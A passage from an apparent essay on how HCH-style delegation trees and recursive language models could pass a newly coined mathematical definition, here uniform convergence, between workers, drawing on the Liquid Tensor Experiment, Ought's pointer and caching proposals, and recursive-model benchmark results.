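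In the arithmetic setting, choosing by a good score yielded about five times as many items as choosing at random, although that was still only 24 of 180, or 13%. FERMAT reached addition, multiplication and divisibility when it started from almost nothing, and powers and prime numbers when it started from arithmetic.

EvoAbstract is also a small test of naming recurring patterns, though the patterns were in the scoring programs rather than in the mathematics. The named parts helped slightly with arithmetic, but results varied much more between runs. In the other two settings, they sped up the search early and then held it back, because the language model kept reusing the same parts and stopped producing anything different. A tree that names its patterns too early could get stuck in the same way.

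The most informative result for HCH involves prime numbers. By the time FERMAT found them, its network of concepts had grown so large that the program could not do any valuable work with them.

FERMAT ran for a minute at a time with small models and a simple prover, so its totals don't indicate what a large tree could do. The reward is a more serious limitation because it depended on a list of targets that people already valued, and a tree looking for a new concept has no such list.

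A new definition may be hard to score before people have used it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied a similar problem in the Mathlib library, whose contributors list the main theorems and definitions of each file. He tested how well a program could predict their choices, measured by the chance that it ranked a listed item above an unlisted one, so 0.5 is guessing. For theorems, features of the statement and proof reached 0.78, and data about later use added nothing. For definitions, the corresponding features reached only 0.61, while data about later use reached 0.68. A language model that rated the definitions scored 0.55. His main judge was a model from 2024, and a current one might do better. But Gangloff also checked the library's history and found that the form of a definition did not predict how much people would go on to use it.

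He also looked at close variants, which bears on the choice between uniform convergence and the minimal repair. A language model wrote duller versions of theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and the judge then tried to pick the original from each group. With trivial versions removed, the judge succeeded in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for random choice. A model trained on measurable features succeeded in 62%, but it used the text that came before the theorem in the file, which was written by people who were leading up to the theorem. Without such hindsight, most of the advantage disappeared.

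Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. In a tree, the worker who coins a definition can't judge it this way, because her time will run out before anyone has used it. She has to pass it on without knowing whether it is any good.

### The mathematics of 2026

By 2026, AI systems were producing research mathematics, which should be better evidence than programs that rediscover the primes. Gangloff mentions two results. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture with a counterexample that mathematicians have since checked. Anthropic's model Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, largely on its own.

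He judged that such contributions stayed within a relatively fixed conceptual framework and pursued objectives already stated in it. The two examples fit this description. Erdős's conjecture came with its own vocabulary, and the model had to find a counterexample in that vocabulary to refute it. Claude needed many definitions in Lean to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, but the mathematics behind the proof already existed.

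So the evidence here is of proofs, counterexamples and formalisation, rather than of new definitions that other people have taken up. But this is one mathematician's assessment, and he did not count the definitions in the year's results. If we judge definitions by their use, it is also too early to judge one that an AI system coined in 2026, since people have had a few months at most to use it, just as it would have been too early to judge uniform convergence in the spring of 1848.

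## What to write in the message that passes the concept on

Suppose a worker has just worked out the definition of uniform convergence and has ten minutes left. She knows which step of the old proof failed, which other repairs she considered, and how the graphs of $x^n$ behave near 1. Other workers will get only what she types in those ten minutes, so she has to decide what they need.

### The translation problem

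Harth raises a difficulty she calls the translation problem. To pass on an insight, a node has to turn it into text, and the reader then has to turn the text back into an insight. A worker whose subtree spends 1,000 hours on a question only reads the reply and doesn't do the 1,000 hours of thinking herself. She also can't fit everything she understands about the problem into her question, so some of it never reaches her subtree.

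Harth says one consequence is that skills are hard to pass on. People pick up some abilities, often the ones they call intuition, only by working through many examples. If that takes longer than a worker has, she can't acquire the ability, however good the message is.

Another consequence is that workers can miss important by-products of their questions. Suppose a worker asks a question $q$, and the node that receives it asks $q'$ because the answer might help. Even if $q'$ turns out to matter more for the overall problem than $q$, the first worker never learns this, because she gets only a finished answer to $q$. Harth's example is Ideal Debate, a concept from his own series of posts. It is an idealised version of a scheme in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He used the concept throughout the series, but he believes it started as a footnote.

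Uniform convergence could easily get lost in this way. If the top worker asks whether limits of continuous functions are always continuous, "No, look at $x^n$" is a complete and correct answer, so whoever found the repair has to volunteer it. A standing instruction might help, such as asking workers to end every reply with a line about anything they had to define along the way. This adds one sentence to each reply, but workers will still leave out a definition they regard as a mere patch.

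### Two messages about uniform convergence

The shortest useful message is just the definition. (Both messages here are illustrations.)

> Functions $f_n$ converge uniformly to $f$ on a set $D$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is an $N$ such that $|f_n(x)-f(x)| < \varepsilon$ for all $n \ge N$ and all $x$ in $D$.

That takes her a minute. With the other nine, she could add this:

> The same $N$ has to work for every $x$.
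>
> If the $f_n$ are continuous on $D$, so is $f$. If $D$ is also the interval from $a$ to $b$, the areas under the $f_n$ tend to the area under $f$. The slopes of the $f_n$ need not tend to the slope of $f$. For example, the functions $\sin(nx)/\sqrt{n}$ converge uniformly to 0, but their slopes at 0 are $\sqrt{n}$.
>
> To test for uniform convergence, you can check whether how large the gap between $f_n$ and $f$ gets anywhere on $D$ tends to 0. For $x^n$ between 0 and ½, the largest gap is $1/2^n$, so the convergence is uniform. Between 0 and 1 it is not, because for every $n$ there are points just below 1 where the gap is almost 1. It also fails for $x^n(1-x^n)$ between 0 and 1, even though the limit is continuous, because the gap always reaches ¼.
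>
> It may help when you want to carry a property of the $f_n$ over to their limit and your argument picks $n$ before $x$.
>
> I needed it because the obvious proof that $f$ is continuous at $x_0$ uses one $n$ for all points near $x_0$, while ordinary convergence only gives an $n$ for each point.

Including the definition, the longer message has about 240 words and takes a little over a minute to read. Most of it is logically redundant, since its claims about particular functions, continuity and areas all follow from the definition. A reader could work them out given unlimited time, but in the tree she has only an hour, and she needs it to answer her own question.

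Suppose her question is whether $1 + x/2 + x^2/4 + x^3/8 + \dots$ is a continuous function of $x$ between 0 and 1. After $n$ terms, the remainder is at most $2/2^n$ for every $x$ in that range, so the convergence is uniform, and she can conclude from the long message that the sum is continuous. The whole argument takes two lines. The short message doesn't mention continuity, so she has no reason to check for uniform convergence. If she checked anyway, she would still have to prove that it implies continuity, which means finding the three-term inequality again. The specification, which is the list of properties she can rely on, is the part of the message that saves her from repeating this work.

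The non-examples help a reader notice when she has misread the definition. If she mixes up the order of the quantifiers, she ends up with ordinary convergence. The example of $x^n$ between 0 and ½ won't reveal the mistake, because $x^n$ converges there in both senses. The same functions between 0 and 1 will, because they fit her reading but the message lists them as a non-example. Another reader might remember only that uniform convergence has something to do with continuous limits, and $x^n(1-x^n)$ shows her that a continuous limit isn't enough. A good non-example is therefore one that would qualify under a likely misunderstanding, and an author who recently made that mistake herself is well placed to choose it.

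The sentence that begins "Try it when" is a cue for when to use the concept. It is the closest the message comes to conveying a skill, and the message's author has to guess what problems her readers will have. Some anecdotal evidence supports including such a line. In Ought's 2018 experiment, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it on. One participant recalled sometimes finding ten pages of notes about everything people had tried, with no clear next step. That participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a step that didn't require understanding the whole problem.

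The reason for the definition comes last. Most readers can do without it, but it helps those whose problem doesn't quite fit the definition. For example, the series $1 + x + x^2 + \dots$ doesn't converge uniformly for $x$ from 0 up to but not including 1, because the remainder after $n$ terms is $x^n/(1-x)$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1. A worker who has only the specification has to stop here, but one who also knows the reason can see that the proof only needs one $n$ that works for all the points *near* $x_0$. Every $x_0$ below 1 has a neighbourhood that stays a fixed distance from 1, and the convergence is uniform there, so the sum is continuous at every point in the range.

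HCH has two advantages over ordinary mathematical writing here. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) lists several ways mathematical texts confuse readers. For example, some communities assume without saying so that all rings are commutative, and Hassler Whitney's book on integration uses "smooth" for functions with just one continuous derivative, where a modern reader would usually expect infinitely many. A worker in the tree writes for copies of herself, who share her habits and the vocabulary she had at the start of the day. She can also test a draft on readers with exactly the intended reader's background, which few authors can do. She sends it to a few fresh copies with a small exercise, sees where they go wrong, and adds the missing sentence.

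### Hiding the construction

A specification can leave out a lot. Harth gives an example from a linear algebra textbook. Let $T$ be a linear operator on seven-dimensional real space, and let $I$ be the operator that leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times sends every vector to 0. The exercise is to prove that $T^2+T+I$ is never nilpotent.

Because 7 is odd, a standard theorem guarantees a nonzero vector $v$ that $T$ merely multiplies by some number $\lambda$. Then

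$$(T^2+T+I)v = (\lambda^2+\lambda+1)v = \left(\left(\lambda+\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac34\right)v .$$

Let $\alpha$ be the coefficient of the last $v$. It is positive because a square is never negative. Applying the operator $k$ times multiplies $v$ by $\alpha^k$, which is never 0, so the operator isn't nilpotent.

Now suppose one worker does the first part and another finishes. The message between them can be a single line: there are a number $\alpha > 0$ and a vector $v \neq 0$ such that $(T^2+T+I)v = \alpha v$. The second worker can finish from this line alone, without knowing the theorem about odd dimensions, the trick of completing the square, or even that $\lambda$ exists.

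Harth used this example to defend Debate, where an expert who already knows the proof chooses how to divide it and the judge only has to check one of the pieces. He doesn't think it carries over to someone who still has to find the proof. That seems right, because somebody had to realise that a positive multiple of $v$ would be enough, and the line about $\alpha$ gives no hint of how to see that. But a tree that has already found a definition only has to pass it on, which is where a specification works best.

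Even then, the author can leave out too much. Suppose a third worker wants to show that $T^2+T+\tfrac12 I$ isn't nilpotent either. This operator multiplies $v$ by $\alpha - \tfrac12$, so she needs to rule out $\alpha = \tfrac12$. From the message, she knows only that $\alpha$ is positive. The construction, which she can't see, shows that $\alpha$ is at least $\tfrac34$, which would rule this out. Commelin and Topaz describe the same problem in published mathematics, where authors cite "the proof of" a lemma because the proof shows more than the lemma states. The first worker could have written "$\alpha \ge \tfrac34$" without extra work. She should state the strongest fact she has already proved, if it is no longer than the weaker one.

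Some knowledge doesn't fit into a specification. Commelin and Topaz mention connectivity reduction, a technique that proves theorems about graphs and similar objects by reducing them to connected cases. The objects, the meaning of "connected" and the way the pieces fit together all vary, so the strategy generalises but no single theorem covers every use. The three-term inequality is somewhat similar. Analysts use variants of it in many proofs that have nothing to do with uniform convergence, but a worker who relies only on the finished theorem will never see the inequality.

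### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Mathematicians have worked from specifications on a much larger scale. In July 2019 Peter Scholze spent a week proving a theorem about liquid vector spaces, part of his project with Dustin Clausen to give topology new foundations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he worked in his head and wrote down almost nothing. By Thursday he had everything except one piece. He finished on Friday because he had no time to work over the weekend and doubted that even he could rebuild the argument in his head on Monday.

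Scholze wrote the proof down that November but wasn't certain it was correct. In December 2020 he publicly challenged others to check it with Lean. Johan Commelin, then at the University of Freiburg, led the effort, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and about fifteen people contributed. By the end of May 2021 they had verified the part that worried Scholze most, and they verified the full theorem in July 2022.

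Commelin and Adam Topaz, who also led the project, explain that the group divided the work using abstraction boundaries, which separate how a mathematical object is built from how it behaves. A specification describes the behaviour, and everyone else uses only the specification. The group often wrote the specification before building the object. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing definition or proof, so a contributor could declare an object, list its properties, and let others start using them immediately.

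They did this for Ext groups, which appear in the theorem. Roughly, Ext takes two objects and produces a sequence of groups, $\mathrm{Ext}^0, \mathrm{Ext}^1, \mathrm{Ext}^2$ and so on. The placeholder came with a few requirements, including that $\mathrm{Ext}^0$ match the group of maps from the first object to the second and that the groups link up into long exact sequences. Others could build on these properties right away, and they couldn't accidentally rely on the inner workings of Ext because those hadn't been written yet.

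Commelin posted pieces of the proof on a discussion board, and people picked those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on a statement called Gordan's lemma, which was close to his own field. Commelin (2022) reports in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* that contributors didn't need to understand the big picture. They probably couldn't have, since Commelin and Topaz say the main theorem rests on several thousand definitions. Even 1,000 messages of 240 words each would take about 20 hours to read.

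This is good evidence that people can use concepts without knowing how anyone arrived at them, at least if they have the right training. Mehta had years of relevant experience and a week to work, and Lean's checks showed contributors when a piece didn't fit. A worker in HCH may have only an hour and no background in the field.

The project also shows that a short message can take more work to use than a long one. Buzzard (2025), a mathematician at Imperial College London who took part, recalls that Scholze's notes reduced the theorem to a more concrete statement in under ten lines and then proved it in about eight pages. The group formalised the eight pages in six months, but the ten lines took more than a year because they relied on a great deal of theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. A worker who limits her replies to ten lines may therefore still leave her reader with a lot of work.

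### Who needed to see the whole

Scholze was always available on the discussion board to answer questions and explain steps. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) credits him with "continuous mathematical support". In *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Commelin (2023) quotes Scholze's guess, after the first stage, at who understood the proof besides its authors: the computer and Commelin.

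Commelin didn't start out that way. He says his attempts to understand the proof on paper all "failed dramatically", and that his understanding grew gradually during the formalisation. So the person who hands out the tasks doesn't have to understand everything at the start. But Commelin kept that job for a year and a half, and in the second year he still remembered what he had learned in the first. The project resembled a strong HCH tree with two permanent members, which is more than HCH allows.

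Those two also noticed things that weren't in any specification. When Scholze posed the challenge, he didn't understand why his own argument worked, or why it had to leave the real numbers for a more arithmetic setting. To prove Gordan's lemma, the group had to formalise a good deal of convex geometry. Watching this, Scholze realised that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers. The specified output was only a verified lemma, and Scholze had this further insight because he was following the work and knew what he had failed to understand. A parent who had received only "Gordan's lemma: done" would have missed it, just as Harth fears. The insight didn't settle everything. In another 2023 talk with the same title, Commelin was still asking what makes the proof work and why it passes through arithmetic.

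Lean imposes a strict version of this loss. After it has checked a proof, later work can use the statement but nothing constructed inside the proof. To reuse a construction, someone has to move it out of the proof and make it a named definition. Workers in a tree would need the same habit, and they would have to guess which constructions are worth defining separately.

### Definitions that had to change

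The group didn't get all its definitions right the first time. Commelin describes writing the key statements using placeholder definitions, adjusting several of the definitions and lemmas, and assigning the proofs only once these had stopped changing. Sometimes the group still had to rework large proofs or libraries later, which he calls painful. He doesn't say how often this happened.

Ext was one of the definitions that changed. The first working version took single objects, but the proof turned out to need Ext for complexes, which are sequences of objects connected by maps. Commelin and Topaz say that results that used only the listed properties should still work after such a change, while those that depend on the inner workings may break, and Lean catches the errors. Changing something that many people already use can take a lot of work. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor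 Experiment* describes one revision of Mathlib that modified 117 files. Commelin advises writing the specification early, because a specification is much easier to revise than a library. A worker who coins a definition in her last ten minutes probably hasn't found its final form, so she should tell readers which properties they can expect to survive.

A specification can lead to a better object. Scholze's proof used constructions called Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalised. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* explains that the proof needed two of their properties. Once the group had written these down, they could look for other constructions with both. They found that a simpler one, due to MacLane, would do, though they needed a new lemma to connect it to the rest of the proof. The list of requirements helped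 them replace a concept with one that already existed, so they only had to recognise it.

Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended concept. The main theorem states that certain Ext groups are zero. If someone had defined Ext so that it was always zero, Lean would have accepted a trivial proof of a meaningless statement. Scholze considered it unfeasible for a person to check all the definitions, so the group added a folder of examples to show that they behave as mathematicians expect. One shows that $\mathrm{Ext}^1(\mathbb{Z}/n, \mathbb{Z}/n)$ is a copy of $\mathbb{Z}/n$, the integers modulo $n$, which rules out an Ext that is always zero. Commelin and Topaz compare this to the duck test: something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck is probably a duck. A worker who receives a definition from a distant branch can't verify its history, but she can run a few examples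 in minutes.

### Several ways to see one concept

Specifications support proofs well, but mathematicians usually understand a concept in more than one way. Baanen (2025), in *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library*, points out that they can think of the real numbers as built from sequences, as cuts in the rational numbers, or as the only ordered field with certain properties, but that they must pick one when working on a computer. The choice need not matter for proofs, because someone who uses only the properties that every version shares can ignore the construction. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* lists a few such properties for the real numbers and notes that any two systems with them match up in exactly one way.

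The choice does matter to someone who is looking for an idea. Uniform convergence has at least four equivalent descriptions:

- After some stage $N$, the error is below $\varepsilon$ at every point.
- The largest gap between $f_n$ and $f$ tends to 0.
- If you draw a band of any width around the graph of $f$, the graphs of the $f_n$ eventually stay inside it.
- However you choose a point $x_n$ for each $n$, the difference $f_n(x_n) - f(x_n)$ tends to 0.

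The band is useful for guessing whether convergence is uniform, and the gap is useful for proving that it is. The moving point, which is close to what Cauchy used in 1853, is best for showing that convergence is not uniform, because one bad choice of points is enough.

The author should probably add all four descriptions to her message, which would take about 60 more words, so that her readers know the descriptions agree. But an experienced analyst also switches to the right description without deciding to, and readers won't learn to do that from 60 words. According to Harth, it is one of the skills that take many examples to learn.

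### Whether to pass on the theory

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex et al., 2019) suggests that more explanation can hurt, even when the reader has time for it. In the experiment, people tried to improve the way they used a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Passing on a theory of why something worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that a theory led people to stop experimenting too early.

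The parallel with mathematics is loose. A worker can check a claim about uniform convergence against its definition, whereas a theory about a physical tool may be wrong without anyone noticing. If the harm does come from lost experimentation, a worker with an hour also has less experimentation to lose. But even a correct explanation can narrow a search. Abel's advice to restrict Cauchy's theorem to power series was sound, but a successor who followed it would have had little reason to search the proof for a condition that covers more functions. Similarly, a worker who reads that uniform convergence was invented to fix a theorem about continuity may not think of trying it on problems about areas.

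So the author should put the definition and its properties first, and label the reason as the history of one problem. In a strong tree, she can replace the reason with a pointer to it. A worker working on $1 + x + x^2 + \dots$ could then open the pointer when the specification isn't enough, and the others wouldn't have to read the reason.

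## How other branches get hold of the concept

The worker can send her message about uniform convergence only to her parent. Suppose she works on continuity, five levels below the top of the tree. In another branch, also five levels down, a worker needs the same condition to prove something about areas. The top worker is their only common ancestor. In weak HCH the definition therefore has to travel up five levels inside answers, then down five levels inside questions.

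### Ten retellings

Suppose, for illustration, that a worker who passes on the definition in her own words preserves its meaning 95% of the time. The chance that it survives ten hops is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 .$$

In the ten-level tree from the relativity estimate, two workers at the bottom can be 18 hops apart, which lowers the chance that the concept arrives intact to about 40%. The damage may also be hard to spot. If a worker along the way changes "one $N$ for all $x$" to "an $N$ for each $x$", the worker at the far end receives the definition of ordinary pointwise convergence under the new concept's name.

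Verbatim copying avoids this loss, because the tenth copy is the same as the first. The last reader can still misunderstand the text, but it no longer matters whether the people in between understood it. However, each of them must be willing to use 240 words of a short message on a concept she may not need herself, and a sensible worker would be tempted to summarise.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* concedes a similar problem with goals. After 100 layers of delegation, the last assistant would by default have an extremely distorted version of what the first person cares about. Zhu proposes training assistants to check with whoever sent them when they are unsure. This can work for definitions passed down the tree, since a confused worker can return a request for clarification and her parent can ask again. It fails for definitions passed up the tree in weak HCH, because the worker who wrote the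 definition is gone once she has answered. A worker also won't know to ask if a garbled definition reads well.

Which branches can use the concept also depends on when its definition reaches the top worker. If it comes back with her sixth answer, she can include it only in her last four questions. The first five branches will already have finished, and she would have to use some of those four questions to reopen them.

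A worker who has the definition of a new concept can't tell which workers further down will need it, so the safe policy is to copy it into every later question at every level. But each definition takes about a minute to read, so 480 of them would fill a worker's entire eight-hour day.

### What sharing saves

If the definition doesn't travel, each branch has to derive it again, as Vaniver expected would happen with lemmas in a comment on Christiano's post. Let $m$ be the number of branches that need the concept, $R$ the cost of deriving it and $r$ the cost of reading it. Then the total costs are

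$$mR \quad\text{without sharing, and}\quad R + mr \quad\text{with it.}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 branches, $R = 200$ and $r = 1$. Deriving the concept in every branch takes 200,000 units of work, while deriving it once and reading it in every branch takes 1,200. Sharing takes less work even when only two branches need the concept.

However, the formula assumes that the definition reaches exactly the branches that need it, and most of the saving depends on this. If those 1,000 branches are scattered among 100,000 and workers copy the definition into all of them, the total work rises to 100,200, which saves only half. With a million branches it would be 1,000,200, more than if the 1,000 each derived the definition themselves.

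The comparison also assumes that every branch would find the concept if it tried. Abel had the counterexample in 1826 and didn't find uniform convergence, so some branches would probably spend their 200 units without finding it either. Those branches could solve the problem only if another branch shared the concept with them.

However, a mistake spreads as easily as a good definition, because every branch that reads the shared text inherits its faults. If 1,000 branches derived the concept separately, a faulty version would disagree with the others, and somebody might notice. The tree could derive the concept three times, compare the results and share the best one, which would still take only 1,600 units. But three copies of the same person may make the same mistake.

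### Pointers to text

Ought introduces pointers with the example of sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to fit into a question. The sender puts brackets around part of her message, and the recipient sees only a mark such as #1 in place of that part until he opens the pointer. Ought also built Mosaic, a prototype web app that lets people split up questions using pointers.

With pointers, the inventor of uniform convergence can send up one line, such as "I needed a new condition, see #1". Nobody on the route has to read or retype the 240 words, and the worker on areas gets them exactly as the inventor wrote them. Pointers also remove most of the burden of sending the definition to people who don't need it.

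Sending a pointer doesn't guarantee that it arrives. If each of ten workers remembers to forward it 95% of the time, it arrives 60% of the time, the same figure as before. But failures are easier to notice, because the worker gets nothing instead of a subtly wrong definition.

A bare #1 also gives her no reason to open it. The label has to mention a problem she recognises as hers, and "a condition that keeps limits continuous" will mean little to somebody working on areas. She may have to open more than one text, because a definition may contain pointers to other new terms. If each definition uses two others and there are seven layers, the median depth in one count of Mathlib, she could have 127 texts to open. At a minute each, this takes more than two hours. If she can rely on the top specification, she can skip nearly all of that reading.

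Ought deliberately made the data behind a pointer unchangeable so that each worker has a simple job, which is to return whatever would most help the person who asked her. If she could alter text that strangers in distant branches were reading, it would be less clear what she should try to do. But a shared stock of concepts seems to need a memory that everybody can write to, like the one in the version of strong HCH in Zhu's FAQ. Under Ought's rule, a worker on continuity has no duty to help the worker on areas. To add to a shared memory, she would need a second instruction, to file anything that might help somebody else, and she would have to guess what that is.

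### Pointers to the inventor

A reader may want to ask something that the text doesn't cover. Ought's scheme lets her message another worker through a pointer such as @1. She gets back a reply and a new pointer, @2, to that worker as he is after the exchange, while @1 still points to him as he was before. Both pointers lead to snapshots that never change, and anyone who has a pointer can include it in a message.

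For example, the worker with the series $1 + x + x^2 + \dots$ could ask the inventor whether it is enough for the convergence to be uniform near each point. Neither of them needs to know in advance which detail will matter. But she does need a snapshot of the inventor from after the discovery, because an earlier one would lack the concept of uniform convergence.

Because snapshots don't change, many readers can question the inventor without affecting each other's conversations. But each version of the inventor hears from only one reader unless someone combines the conversations. Otherwise, even if half the readers have trouble with the same sentence in her message, she won't find out and the sentence won't be fixed.

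With real people, somebody else has to answer from the inventor's notes, which may not contain what the reader wants to know.

### Cached answers

A tree can also save every answer with its question, then check whether a new question already has a saved answer before starting a worker. This solves Vaniver's problem when two branches ask for the same lemma in the same words, because the second branch gets the saved answer at once.

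Caching is more powerful when combined with pointers. Suppose a worker receives the question "Is the sum of the series #1 continuous?" and, without opening #1, asks for a bound on the remainder that doesn't depend on $x$. Because she chose this step without knowing which series it was, the tree can reuse it for every series. A good method for a whole class of problems then reaches every branch that asks the question in this form, without anyone deliberately passing it on.

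Matching questions can miss a concept that their answers share. Someone who asks when limits preserve continuity and someone who asks when they preserve areas need the same condition, but they have asked different questions. Ought suggests a program that learns when two differently worded questions are likely to mean the same thing. Such a program would correctly treat these two questions as different, so it would not reveal the shared concept in their answers.

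Ought treats caching as a way to save labour that doesn't affect what the tree can do in principle. That is correct for the ideal tree, where the workers are perfect copies and any two with the same question in the same situation would give the same answer anyway. But a real system has a limited budget, and may be able to do a derivation once but not 1,000 times. A cache also preserves bad answers. If the first worker to consider limits of continuous functions replies "No, look at $x^n$", everyone who asks later gets the counterexample and nobody looks for the repair.

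### When the definition changes

In the schemes so far, an answer can't change once a worker sends it, so Ought also considers workspaces that stay open. A workspace is the page that shows a worker her question, her subquestions and their answers. After she replies, the system can show the page to another worker and ask for a small improvement. If he changes the answer, the system passes the change to the parent's workspace and marks that workspace as stale, meaning somebody has to look at it again. If he rewords a subquestion, that subquestion's workspace becomes stale.

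This is how uniform convergence could reach branches that have already finished. When the definition arrives, the top worker's page changes, somebody revises the questions on it, and the finished branches reopen. If a correction makes a page stale, but the worker who rechecks it finds that her answer still holds, the correction spreads no further.

Rechecking can take a lot of work. If 1,000 branches rely on a definition and each needs 5 units of work to recheck its results after a revision, one revision takes 5,000 units, about four times the work of originally deriving and distributing the concept. After 40 revisions, sharing has taken more work than 1,000 separate derivations would have. The tree can reduce this work by recording which listed property each branch used, so that no branch has to recheck its results when a new construction has the same specification.

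The system can mark a page only if it has recorded the page's connection to the definition. It can record that a worker opened #1 and mark her page when a new version appears, but it can't do this for someone who retyped the definition from memory in an answer to a third person. Editing creates another problem, because a worker who sees only the latest revision doesn't know why it differs from the one before. He may shorten the definition by removing words that somebody added to exclude a counterexample.

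Each worker sees only one workspace, so an algorithm has to choose which page to improve next. Ought leaves open how it should choose and how to divide a budget among pages that never close. Ought thinks looping over all the pages may be good enough in theory, but in the ten-level tree this would mean more than a billion tasks per round.

Unchangeable pointers avoid the cascade, since an argument that cites the old text remains correct about the old text. But its author doesn't learn that a better definition exists. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a compromise for a similar problem in software. Agents may be in the middle of a task when the system is updated, so the old and new versions run side by side while traffic gradually moves to the new one. A tree could likewise let current workers finish with the old definition and give new workers the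 revised one. But a parent may then combine answers that rest on different versions.

### One name for two conditions

Combining incompatible answers can go wrong even if nobody revises anything. Suppose one branch defines "uniform convergence" as the message does. Another branch needs only that every point has some neighbourhood in which one $N$ works for all points, and happens to give this weaker condition the same name.

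The functions $n^2x(1-x)^n$, defined for $0 < x \le 1$, shrink to 0 together near any fixed $x_0$ in this range, so workers in the second branch report that the functions converge uniformly to 0. The first branch has a correct theorem that when functions converge uniformly on an interval like this one, the areas under them converge to the area under their limit. A parent who combines the two reports concludes that the areas tend to 0, but they tend to 1. Both branches did their work correctly, and neither report contains an error that the parent could find.

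Pointers help here if workers cite them instead of names, because #1 and #2 differ even when both concepts are called "uniform convergence". Giving one condition two names is less dangerous. The main harm is that people who know one name miss the theorems filed under the other.

Somebody has to see both definitions to catch either accident. A quick check is to test each definition against the other's examples and non-examples. This is manageable for two definitions, but 1,000 definitions make 499,500 pairs. The tree could delegate all these comparisons, but if each takes one unit, they would use about 500,000 units, far more than the tree saved by sharing uniform convergence. It would therefore have to limit the checks to definitions with similar names or uses.

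### Looking for something without knowing its name

Workers could also search for what they need. Ought's reflection command, which turns the whole tree into data, can include the ancestors of the worker who uses it. She can then look up why somebody asked her question instead of sending a message. In principle, the worker on areas could find the definition even if no one had forwarded it.

An exhaustive search would take too much work. The ten-level tree has about 1.1 billion workspaces, so reading each one for a minute would take roughly 2.3 million eight-hour days, and 480 such searches would take as much work as the original computation. Copying a definition into every question would take the same amount of work as one search, since it also requires a minute of reading per workspace.

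An index takes much less time. If every page lists ten headings and the tree has filed a million definitions, a worker reaches the one she wants after six pages, which takes six minutes, or a tenth of her time if she has an hour. But whoever wrote the definition of uniform convergence probably filed it under continuity, where someone working on areas wouldn't look. Each worker who finds a new use for a definition could add a heading, so the index would improve with use, but it would give little help to the first worker who needs the concept for areas.

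A person in another branch may not look for the concept at all. She sees only a difficult proof and perhaps an ugly extra assumption that makes it work. Neither shows her that she lacks a concept, let alone that somebody has already found it. She could be given a standing instruction to describe her obstacle and search for similar ones before she starts. Anthropic similarly advises its research agents to examine all the available tools first, because an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's chat messages won't find it.

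Reflection may also fail when a tree most needs it to find concepts. Ought warns that a tree may have to be good at solving complex problems in small pieces before it can inspect itself well enough to improve at solving them. Recognising that patches in two distant branches share one idea is such a problem.

### Language models that call themselves

Several AI systems now delegate work to copies of themselves, and some share information much as the weak tree does. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause, hand a subproblem to a fresh run of itself, and continue with the returned answer added to its text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this arrangement as a stack of frames in which the running model reads only the top frame. A definition a child works out disappears with its frame unless the child includes it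 in the answer.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, added something close to pointers. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and often does worse as the text gets longer. Their system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The main model initially sees only a few facts about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code that opens parts of the text, sends them to other model calls and stores the replies in further variables. The main model sees only the beginning of any long output, so it has to work with text it hasn't read.

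Once a call has returned a new definition, a short loop can paste it verbatim into a thousand later prompts, which would take the parent almost no work. Each recipient still has to read the definition, and the main model still has to decide that they should.

The researchers tested the system on questions about large collections of code (CodeQA), questions whose answers lie scattered among 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), questions that depend on nearly every line of a text (OOLONG), and questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries (OOLONG-Pairs). With GPT-5 as the main model, the scores out of 100 were:

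| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises when its window is full | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

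BrowseComp-Plus gives the best comparison between summaries and pointers, because its 6 to 11 million tokens (word fragments) are far too many for GPT-5's window. An agent that could return to the original text scored 88.0 even without delegating, while the summarising agent scored 70.5. Part of the gap may be because a much smaller model wrote the summaries to save money. The OOLONG texts fit into the window, so the summarising agent probably had little to summarise there, and its low scores don't measure how much detail summaries lose.

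OOLONG-Pairs resembles the search for conflicting definitions because the system must consider nearly all pairs. GPT-5 alone almost completely failed, while three levels of calls reached 76.0. The texts in this test are only about 32,000 tokens long, and the question gives the criteria for matching entries. Two definitions that conflict in one unusual case would be harder to recognise.

Adding levels can lower performance. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at one level to 26.0 at two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the code that Qwen3-Coder writes, which spread when calls can make further calls. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and also found that one level helped on complex tasks while a second hurt. In one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. The gain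 from depth thus depends heavily on how reliable each worker is, as the ten-hop calculation would suggest.

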